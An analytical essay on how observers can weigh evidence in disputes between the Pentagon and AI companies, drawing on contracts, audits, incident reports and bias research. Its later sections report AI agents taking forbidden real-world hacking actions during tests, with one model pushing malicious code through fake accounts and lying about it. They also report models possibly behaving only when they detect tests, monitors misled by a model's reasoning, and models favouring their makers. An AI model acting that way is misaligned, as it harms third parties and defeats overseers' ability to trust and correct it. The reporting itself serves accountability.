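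Readers may discount both rulings because of who appointed the judges. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, so a cynic would have predicted both results. But Henderson dissented even though a Republican president, George H.W. Bush, appointed her. Like an objection from a supporter, her dissent deserves somewhat more weight because it was less predictable.

Under Bayes' rule, what a reader should infer from the two rulings depends heavily on the reader's opinion of the judges. Suppose a deferential court would uphold 90% of sincere designations and 70% of retaliatory ones that came with a plausible file. The Washington ruling then moves an observer from 50% to 56% confidence that the officials were sincere. Suppose also that Lin would find retaliation in 40% of the cases where it had occurred and 10% of the cases where it had not. The two rulings together then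 put the probability of retaliation at 76%. A reader who would raise that 10% to 30% gets 51%, almost the same as before either ruling.

Those figures rest on the assumption that the motive was either retaliation or sincere concern, but it may have been both. Suppose Hegseth would have designated any company that refused his clause in public, but would simply have dropped one that refused in private. In that case Anthropic's refusal caused the designation, as Katsas found, and so did the publicity, as Lin found. Anthropic should win on those facts under *Mt. Healthy*, because Hegseth would not have designated it without the speech.

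Nobody has evidence of how Hegseth would have treated a private refusal. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so there is no company that objected privately to compare it with. Given his ultimatum, accepting the clause would very likely have spared Anthropic the designation. Public criticism probably made the punishment harsher, especially the parts that went beyond military purchasing, given the insults in the posts and the complaints in Michael's memo. If Anthropic had refused only by email, the Pentagon would probably still have ended the contract, but an outsider cannot say with any confidence whether it would have called the company a security risk.

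## Judging what the company did

The court rulings on Hegseth's motives are little help in judging Anthropic's conduct. To judge a company's conduct, an outsider has to compare its account of itself with something the company does not control, such as the text of a contract, an old promise, an evaluator's findings or the date of an outside event. OpenAI's Pentagon deal is an easy place to start because OpenAI published both a description of its limits and some of the contract's clauses.

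### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military systems on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced their bans on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines". OpenAI said Anthropic shared the first two and that its own contract protected them better than Anthropic's had. On 2 March it added a new clause.

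| Limit as announced | Clause published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with data bought commercially |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Nothing |
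| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that require a human's approval under the same rules | Nothing |

Each clause in the text published on 28 February is narrower than the limit OpenAI announced. The text also begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is very close to the wording Anthropic had refused. Critics focus on that phrase. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract. If the phrase governs everything after it, the limits mostly forbid what is already illegal.

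The weapons clause is the weakest of the three. It depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing, and the sentence that limits the weapons has no date. An unpublished clause may settle the point, since OpenAI published only what it considered the relevant language.

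OpenAI relies less on the contract's wording than its critics do. It said its models would run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It would also run and update its own classifiers, place engineers with security clearances alongside the military's staff, and end the contract if the government broke it. These are practical obstacles to misuse that a court would not have to interpret. But a drone with a network connection could take instructions from a model in a data centre, so the cloud argument covers only weapons that work offline. None of the published clauses gives OpenAI control over the safety software, so outsiders cannot confirm from them the protection OpenAI relies on most.

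If OpenAI has described that control correctly, the Pentagon let OpenAI change the safeguards on a system in use, days before Michael's memo treated a similar power as dangerous for Anthropic to have.

The amendment of 2 March shows at least an arguable gap in the original text. On 28 February OpenAI was confident that the military could not use its models for mass surveillance. Two days later it added language that it said would make its principles as clear as possible. The new clause mentions commercially bought data, which the old one did not. This does not show that anyone planned to exploit the gap. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of something else. OpenAI also reported an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the clause it quoted does not include that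 assurance.

OpenAI is a poor source on Anthropic's contract. It qualified its comparison with "based on what we know" and admitted that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Its statement that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk deserves more weight, because the designation hurt a competitor. But the statement was only mildly against OpenAI's interest, since OpenAI could be designated next.

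After the amendment, OpenAI's claim to have kept Anthropic's limits holds up fairly well for surveillance. For weapons, the published contract is weaker than the announcement, and any protection beyond the contract depends on technical measures that no outsider has inspected.

### Promises to the White House

A contract shows what a company promised, but an observer also needs to know whether such companies keep their promises. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

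The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using material published up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

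OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

The averages for single commitments need careful reading. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related methods of marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models, and many of those passed automatically. The companies scored lowest on security for model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero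 and none of the other five met all three indicators, which caps the average at 20.8%.

A company can keep its promise and still get a low score. The companies promised to publish proof only in the commitment on public reporting, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. Suppose companies that keep a promise document it 70% of the time, and companies that break it produce convincing documents 15% of the time. A zero then lowers an observer's confidence that the company kept the promise from 50% to 26%. For weight security, the figures might be 30% and 5%, and a zero would lower confidence only to 42%.

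A high score, by contrast, can make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They also say they gave credit for good steps even when a company did something contradictory. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Anthropic's 80% is therefore good evidence that it documents its work, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when a promise becomes hard to keep.

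The commitments were also worded so broadly that they were hard to break. The researchers doubted that promises like "advancing privacy" meant much, and recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled.

### A promise withdrawn in February

In the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promises to hold back its own more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. This should lower an observer's confidence in the company's other promises of restraint, especially those that would let competitors get ahead if kept, though withdrawing a promise publicly is different from breaking it secretly.

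Some people will suspect that the Pentagon had something to do with it. The timing fits, and the link is plausible because officials complained that the military depended on Anthropic's decisions, and a supplier that might halt its next model on principle is less dependable. The company also stood to lose a great deal that month, which would have made it harder to keep a promise that required sacrifice.

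The evidence against a link is stronger. The contract dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about when Anthropic would stop developing new models. Nobody has produced a message in which an official asked for the change. Competition is also enough to explain the change, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss while its rivals keep developing.

The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks that the Pentagon's ultimatum caused Anthropic to drop the promise. If Anthropic would have dropped it that year anyway, with each month equally likely, the chance of its doing so in February was about 8%. If the ultimatum caused the change, the chance might be 50%, about six times as high. An observer who initially put the probability of a link at 3%, because the Pentagon had not asked for the change, should raise it to about 16%.

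But the talks had begun the previous autumn, and a change in any month since then would have looked suspicious too. If general pressure from the talks caused the change, it could have come in any of about six months, with perhaps a 15% chance for each. The ratio then drops to 1.8, and the probability of a link rises only from 3% to 5%.

Anthropic's public refusal on 26 February also counts against a link. A company trying to please the Pentagon would probably have given up the limits the Pentagon was complaining about. If such a company would have refused 10% of the time, and a company that dropped the promise for other reasons would have refused 60% of the time, the refusal cancels even the sixfold increase.

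That argument works only against the idea that Anthropic was trying to placate officials. Anthropic may still have chosen to publish unwelcome news while reporters were busy with a bigger story, but that would explain the timing of the announcement, not the reason for the change. The most useful evidence would be a dated draft showing that Anthropic was already preparing to drop the promise before the talks began, because then the Pentagon could not have caused the change. Without such a draft, a journalist can accurately report that Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause and refused to loosen its limits on military use in the same month, but not that one decision explains the other.

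### Right answer, different reasons

Anthropic also publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, which Anthropic had also given unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described.

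In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

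A headline could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic, and many readers would take this as an endorsement of the company's safety work. METR's reasons matter because they determine how long its conclusion will hold. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that it would succeed. If the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance of success is 1%, the risk is 0.1%. If a stronger model is just as likely to make an attempt but has a 20% chance of success, the risk rises to 2%. If training had reduced the chance of an attempt to 0.5%, the stronger model's risk would be only 0.1%. An observer who accepts METR's reasons should therefore expect its conclusion to stop holding as models improve.

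METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. Based on these, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot check this judgement because they cannot see the examples.

Anthropic deserves some credit for this. It gave METR examples that made the company look worse, and METR was able to tell the public so. A company that wanted only an endorsement could have withheld the examples from METR too.

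### Two accounts of the July test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, and in July 2026 one of its tests went wrong. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, so outsiders can compare the company's account with the government's.

AISI had been testing how well AI agents could hack simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and found that some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models made 122 attempts at the tests, and that ten of those attempts included a total of 19 forbidden actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

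In the worst incident, Mythos 5 failed to solve a challenge by permitted means and submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used fake accounts to press the volunteer in charge to accept the code. When an outside developer warned that the code was harmful, Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real harm.

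AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day, 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 attempts. That is consistent with AISI's total of ten if GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came in a single attempt.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it first appears. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two teams worked closely together, read the same transcripts and discussed their findings. On the basic facts, they are closer to one source than two. But an error in one team's reading was more likely to come to light than if Anthropic had investigated alone.

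XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models attacked much less often in repeated tests. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved because they recognised the tests. Anthropic gains if its training explains the improvement, and AISI has less at stake, so AISI's doubt deserves more weight. Models that recognise tests could attack far more often in real situations than in tests. If a model would attack 30% of the time when it thought the situation was real, but recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved in those, it would attack in only 3% of tests.

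The interests are reversed on the question of who was to blame for the incident. AISI looks better if the model was at fault, and Anthropic looks better if the test was. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Some of its instructions also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten attempts with those instructions. An observer can largely accept AISI's disclosure of its own mistake because the admission goes against its interests.

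Anthropic's emphasis changed. In August, before it had finished investigating, it told Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). That was true, but it also shifted attention from one company's model to everyone's tests. By October Anthropic was calling its model's conduct severe dishonesty, which is much harder to explain as public relations.

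AISI's experiments are also relevant to how a developer reports its own tests. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier work with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added information suggesting that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test. They let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would hurt someone. After 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 trials.

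Six of the seven models in that comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. If a developer published only its model's answers to such questions, readers would badly misjudge how the model behaves, even though the answers were reported accurately.

AISI controls what it discloses, just as a company does. It declined interview requests for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and it relies on developers for access to their models. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

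### What an admission earns

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A reader could reasonably have credited the company with candour and assumed that three was the total.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and reported no other cases of similar or greater severity.

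Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the fourth case in July. The episode still shows why observers should credit an admission only for what it contains. Anthropic truthfully said it had found three incidents, but a reader could easily have taken that to mean there were only three, which was false.

Companies can also exploit that slide. Selective disclosure means publishing true facts while holding back others that would change the picture. A modest admission can work better than publishing only good news, which readers usually watch for, because it makes the company seem honest about everything else. Suppose an open company would admit a known incident 95% of the time, and a selective company would admit it 80% of the time because the victims already know and the story will probably come out. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the admission would raise an observer's confidence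 that the company is open from 50% to only 54%. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, so its July disclosure is close to this case.

The September disclosure deserves a little more credit. The fourth incident was seven months old, and a company that wanted to hide it could have tried to leave those transcripts out of the material for METR. But METR was about to examine the company's records, so staying silent was also risky.

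Anthropic's larger search covered only cases of "similar or worse severity", so it may have left out an unknown number of milder ones. Claude did the closer review. AISI noted that Mythos 5's false reasons for thinking its targets were simulated could mislead an automated monitor, and that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for that reason. Another Claude model's reasoning might mislead a Claude reviewer in the same way. METR's investigation is a better test, because Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

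### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission can demand answers that companies would not volunteer. Since August its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

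The requests concern OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's three cases. Reports in October and December still counted three organisations for Anthropic, although the company had added a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, and some reports say Anthropic's did too. Anthropic, however, says a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. If so, Anthropic should be judged less on how it contained its model and more on how it checked its tests.

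By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to investigate each company and could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. The headline of *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) had already used the word "investigates" in October, which is fair in ordinary English but suggests a later legal stage than the Commission described.

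The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests inside a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

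The Commission has not published the replies. If it closes the matter because the exemption applies, it will have decided a legal question, and outsiders will know no more about whether either company took enough care.

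## What analysts, journalists and safety researchers can each do

Observers of these disputes have loyalties too, and those loyalties can affect what they see in the evidence as well as what they conclude from it. Psychologists have tested this by showing the same footage to people with opposing views.

### What partisans see

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the September 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Christian militiamen had done the killing, and much of the coverage was about how far Israel was responsible. Before watching, 68 students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

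| Average answer after watching | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both sides thought the programmes favoured their opponents. They disagreed about the programmes' content and fairness, and even students who agreed on the content judged its fairness differently. On both sides, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their own side. That should worry specialists, although the students rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know most also cared most.

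The effect does not always appear. In pilot studies after the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias in articles about the candidates, and few participants still had strong feelings about the race. But Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies in 2011 and found the effect in many settings.

The Stanford result suggests that complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fair coverage, though editors sometimes treat them as proof. Suppose fair coverage of a bitter dispute draws complaints from both sides 90% of the time, and slanted coverage does so 70% of the time. Such complaints would then raise an editor's confidence that the coverage was fair from 50% to only 56%.

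Loyalty also affects what people see in raw footage. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *‘They Saw a Protest’*, asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit over whether police had been right to break up a demonstration. Everyone watched the same video. Half read that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the others read that they opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a military recruitment centre. The footage came from a real demonstration in Massachusetts, and according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, the researchers had checked with judges and lawyers that either story was believable.

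Among people who valued traditional authority and strong communities, 39% said they saw the protesters blocking pedestrians at the "clinic" and 74% at the "recruitment centre". Among people who valued equality and personal freedom, the figures were 76% and 45%. Some of them may have known what they saw but answered out of loyalty to their side, and a questionnaire cannot rule that out.

A later experiment with different footage found a smaller effect. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, showed 351 Americans 87 seconds of the peaceful 2017 Women's March and asked how often they had seen various things, some of which were not in the video. About 14% of Donald Trump's supporters falsely recalled people breaking windows, against 5% of everyone else. The two groups were equally likely to recall harmless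 things that were not there, such as pets, so the difference was not just a matter of Trump's supporters having worse memories. The researchers did not show a protest that Trump's supporters would have liked, so they did not test whether his opponents make the same mistake.

Professional training may help, but only within the profession's own work. In a later study, Kahan and others gave legal interpretation problems to 253 judges and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public about climate change and marijuana. A lawyer's reading of the supply-chain statute may therefore be much less partisan than their opinion of Hegseth.

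### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does not help much, perhaps because most of them think they already are. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some to be as unbiased as possible and others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be unbiased, both in this experiment and in a second one on judgements of personality.

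Later results are less consistent. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested the technique on people rating a supplier after seeing a high initial figure. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, but had no clear effect on some of their other ratings. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) gave 293 people a criminal case with an innocent suspect and urged some of them to try to disprove their own beliefs. Those who were urged to do this judged his guilt no more accurately than the others. The study suggests that the prompts may have been too brief.

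Considering the opposite could also work without much improving people's judgement. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, notes that people who think of an opposing possibility may simply split the difference. This helps when their first answer was too extreme but hurts when they were right to be confident, so an observer using the technique should look for a specific fact that the opposite view explains better, and keep the original estimate if there is none.

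### Journalists

Reporters who cover an opaque dispute depend on officials and company staff, who can stop talking to them and usually set the terms of any conversation. A reporter who refuses a source anonymity may lose the story to a competitor who grants it.

The big news agencies publish rules for using unnamed sources. The Associated Press allows one only if the material is vital to the story and is information, not opinion or speculation. The source must be reliable, well placed to know, and unwilling to provide the material on any other terms. A manager must know who the source is, the story should explain why the person wanted anonymity, and reporters should normally find a second source. Reuters requires unnamed sources to have direct knowledge or to speak for an authority that does. It publishes a story based on a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases and with special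 approval.

Under the AP's first test, an editor would have cut one of the most quoted lines of the June dispute, the anonymous official's remark that Anthropic took the wrong fork every time, because it is an opinion that nobody has to answer for. The editor would have kept a US official's account of Lutnick's calls with Amodei, which contained checkable facts and partly helped Anthropic. A ban on unnamed sources would have excluded that account too.

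Whether sources have direct knowledge matters more than how many there are, as the Supermicro story showed. "A person familiar with the matter" could have been on the 1 p.m. call on 12 June or heard about it that evening from a colleague. A reporter can usually say which without exposing anyone. Editors also need to keep the attribution when they repeat a claim, which some outlets failed to do with the 90-minute deadline.

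A newsroom could also keep a private record of how each unnamed source's earlier claims turned out, which the public cannot do. If a source with a poor record threatens to go elsewhere, the reporter can answer that such a source is of little use to a competitor either.

Reporters usually avoid taking sides by quoting both, but this can mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided. In a 2004 study of leading American newspapers, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of the sampled articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had concluded that human activity was contributing. In the June dispute, a reporter who gave equal space to the claim that Amodei refused to talk and to Anthropic's denial would have left readers undecided, even though other officials' accounts contradict the claim. Equal space would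 have been just as misleading for Anthropic's early description of Amazon's findings as minor, which the company later had to add detail to.

Reporters should give both parties the same chance to answer and hold them to the same standard of proof, but need not give them equal space. Reporters on deadline often do not yet know which way the evidence leans. In that case, they should report what evidence would settle the matter and who has it.

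### Analysts

Policy analysts, newsletter writers and consultants gain readers by being early and sounding sure. Careful forecasters can look worse in the short run. Suppose two analysts know the same facts, which justify 70% confidence that a court will rule for the government. One writes 70% and the other writes 95%. If the court rules for the government, the bolder analyst gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005, against 0.18 for the careful one. The bolder analyst therefore gets the better score seven times in ten.

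Over many questions the result reverses. When the likelier outcome doesn't happen, the bolder analyst scores 1.8 and the careful one 0.98, so the careful analyst does better on average, at 0.42 against 0.54. Over ten such questions, the careful analyst has about an 85% chance of having the better total score. Readers who remember only the latest dispute will reward the wrong person, so an analyst who wants credit for care has to keep and publish the scores.

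That requires forecasts specific enough to score. In an essay defending Anthropic, recorded on 25 March, Wiblin (2026) said that legal analysts gave the company "a good chance of prevailing in court", probably starting with a preliminary injunction. Judge Lin granted an injunction within days, but the two courts' later rulings went opposite ways. The injunction prediction was specific and came true, but "a good chance of prevailing" didn't specify a court, date or probability, so both his admirers and his critics can claim they were right.

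An analyst writing in December 2026 could give dated probabilities for several open questions, such as whether the full Washington court will agree to rehear the case by the end of March, or whether the European Commission will open a formal investigation of either company by the end of January. The short training in probability that improved volunteers' forecasts in tournaments would help with such questions. It helps less with judging motives, because nobody will ever announce the right answer.

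Heuer's last step, a dated list of what would change the analyst's mind, is more useful for judging motive. An analyst writing one on the weekend after the June order might have included the text of Lutnick's letter, a log of that Friday's calls, and a full description of what Fable had produced for Amazon's researchers. The letter came out on 16 June and Anthropic's fuller description on 30 June, but the call log never appeared. The analyst would have had a reason to reopen the question on both dates, and could have told readers that the call log was still missing.

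Some analysts object that numbers make estimates look more precise than they are, and readers may indeed treat "70%" as a measurement. Giving a range mostly solves this problem, but using words such as "likely" doesn't, because readers supply their own numbers, as the US Army captains did.

### Safety researchers

AI safety researchers often know more about these disputes than anyone else outside the parties, and many of them know it through ties to one of the companies. They may have worked for it, own its shares, live on grants from its investors or employees, or need its permission to test its models. A former employee with $500,000 in shares loses $50,000 if a dispute cuts the company's value by a tenth. Friendships are harder to measure and probably matter more. Government ties matter too, since some researchers advise agencies or hope to work for them.

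A whole field can also share the same sympathies. Wiblin published his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many safety researchers read. A reader replied that they knew nobody in the community who had taken the government's side, and had seen many people become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because its opponent was behaving so badly. One reader's impression is weak evidence about a community, but it is somewhat stronger because this reader also regarded the government as the obvious bad actor.

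A researcher should disclose such ties in enough detail for a reader to judge them. Naming the company, giving the dates, and saying whether the author still owns shares is much more useful than writing "The author previously worked at an AI company." Disclosure has limits, as the coin-jar experiments showed, and it does nothing about a sympathy the author has not noticed. Declining to comment on some questions, or writing with a co-author whose ties run the other way, gives readers more protection. But if everyone with ties stays silent, readers lose much of the technical knowledge.

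Researchers can check for sympathies they haven't noticed by swapping the names in their judgments. This applies the instruction from the death-penalty experiment to companies and governments. Suppose a researcher has written that the June order was a reckless abuse of power. That judgment should still seem right to the researcher if a president they voted for had ordered xAI to withdraw Grok after a rival's engineers got past its safeguards in two days. If it doesn't, the researcher has to find a fact that justifies the difference.

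It is reasonable to expect different things from companies with different track records, but the researcher has to be able to point to those records.

The easiest first step is to avoid loaded words. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Wiblin opened by accusing the Pentagon of doing the same to Anthropic. Both accusations had some basis, since Anthropic was withholding a product and the Pentagon was threatening a designation. A neutral writer would state what each party threatened to do if it did not get its way, so that readers could see that the threats were of very different sizes.

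### Whether neutrality favours the worse side

Observers who try to be neutral can help whichever party behaves worse. A reporter who always settles on the midpoint between two claims rewards exaggeration. Suppose a flaw deserves a 4 out of 10 for seriousness. If an honest company says 4 and an alarmist agency says 10, the reporter will tell readers it is a 7. The company could lower the midpoint to 5 by claiming the flaw was a 0, so the reporter's habit puts the honest party at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to lie.

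Wiblin says neutrality can also fail in a subtler way, when the argument moves from what happened to a general principle that both sides can claim. Critics had called Anthropic's supporters hypocrites for opposing government control of AI after having wanted it. Wiblin, who has argued for such oversight for years, replied that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. He wrote that it was much easier to defend the principle that governments should have some influence over AI than to defend what the Pentagon had done. A panel discussion on "who should control AI" would therefore have favoured the Pentagon while looking balanced.

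Wiblin answered two other criticisms in the same way. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had argued that no state will tolerate a private company with power to rival its army. Wiblin agreed that this might predict how governments behave, but said it could not justify what they do. He added that a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry, since OpenAI and xAI would hardly be safe just because they offered looser contract terms. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Wiblin thought this concern was a reasonable ground for ending the contract, but not for punishing the company afterwards.

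This is a good argument against keeping a fixed distance from both parties as a rule, but it has weaknesses. Wiblin said in March that the government was doing nothing about the wider industry, but Trump's June order on voluntary reviews of new models covered other developers too. Wiblin also cited a YouGov poll for The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it. The poll is evidence of public opinion, but very little evidence about whether the military should have to accept a supplier's restrictions.

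Nearly everyone in a bitter dispute thinks that neutrality favours the other side. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same 36 minutes of television and each group said it favoured the other side, so at least one group was wrong. Observers who abandon neutrality because one party is obviously worse need to have reached that judgement using tests that either party could have failed.

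Observers can ask both sides the same questions and still find that one has more to explain. In the Pentagon case, the government has more to explain than the company about who carried out the risk assessment and when.

### AI assistants

Many journalists and analysts now use AI models to summarise documents and check drafts, and the model's maker may be a party to the dispute they are covering. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether this affects the model's answers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether the article was correct and how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story, without being told which model had written it.

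| Maker | How much kinder its models were to it, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| xAI | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | 4.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 0.4% |
| Meta | −0.3% |
| Google | −1.1% |

The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. On the judges' five-point scale, answers from Anthropic's models were about a fifth of a point more favorable to Anthropic, a difference no reader would notice in a single answer. The method compares models with one another, so it cannot show which answers were accurate. Finke and Casper could not tell why the difference arose. A company might train for it deliberately or introduce it accidentally through training data, or the model might develop it on its own.

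The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. When a story had broken after their training data ended, some answers from two Claude models mentioned that it might be a test, and one answer suggested that the user might be checking whether the model would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. This is a particular problem in a new dispute, because all the news is recent.

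A model can also slant its choice of evidence without saying anything false. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user with an interesting job asked for research relevant to a better-paid but duller offer. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers. When the user would be leaving Anthropic, it cited the paper in 15%. The slant appeared even though Claude mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers about an Anthropic offer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in that test, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

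Hiding the names helps, at least in simple tasks. The same researchers had coding agents pick the best of several answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent favoured answers labelled as Claude's, and OpenAI's favoured answers labelled as GPT's on one of two sets of questions. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling them exactly which columns to load, so that they never saw the labels, removed it from both.

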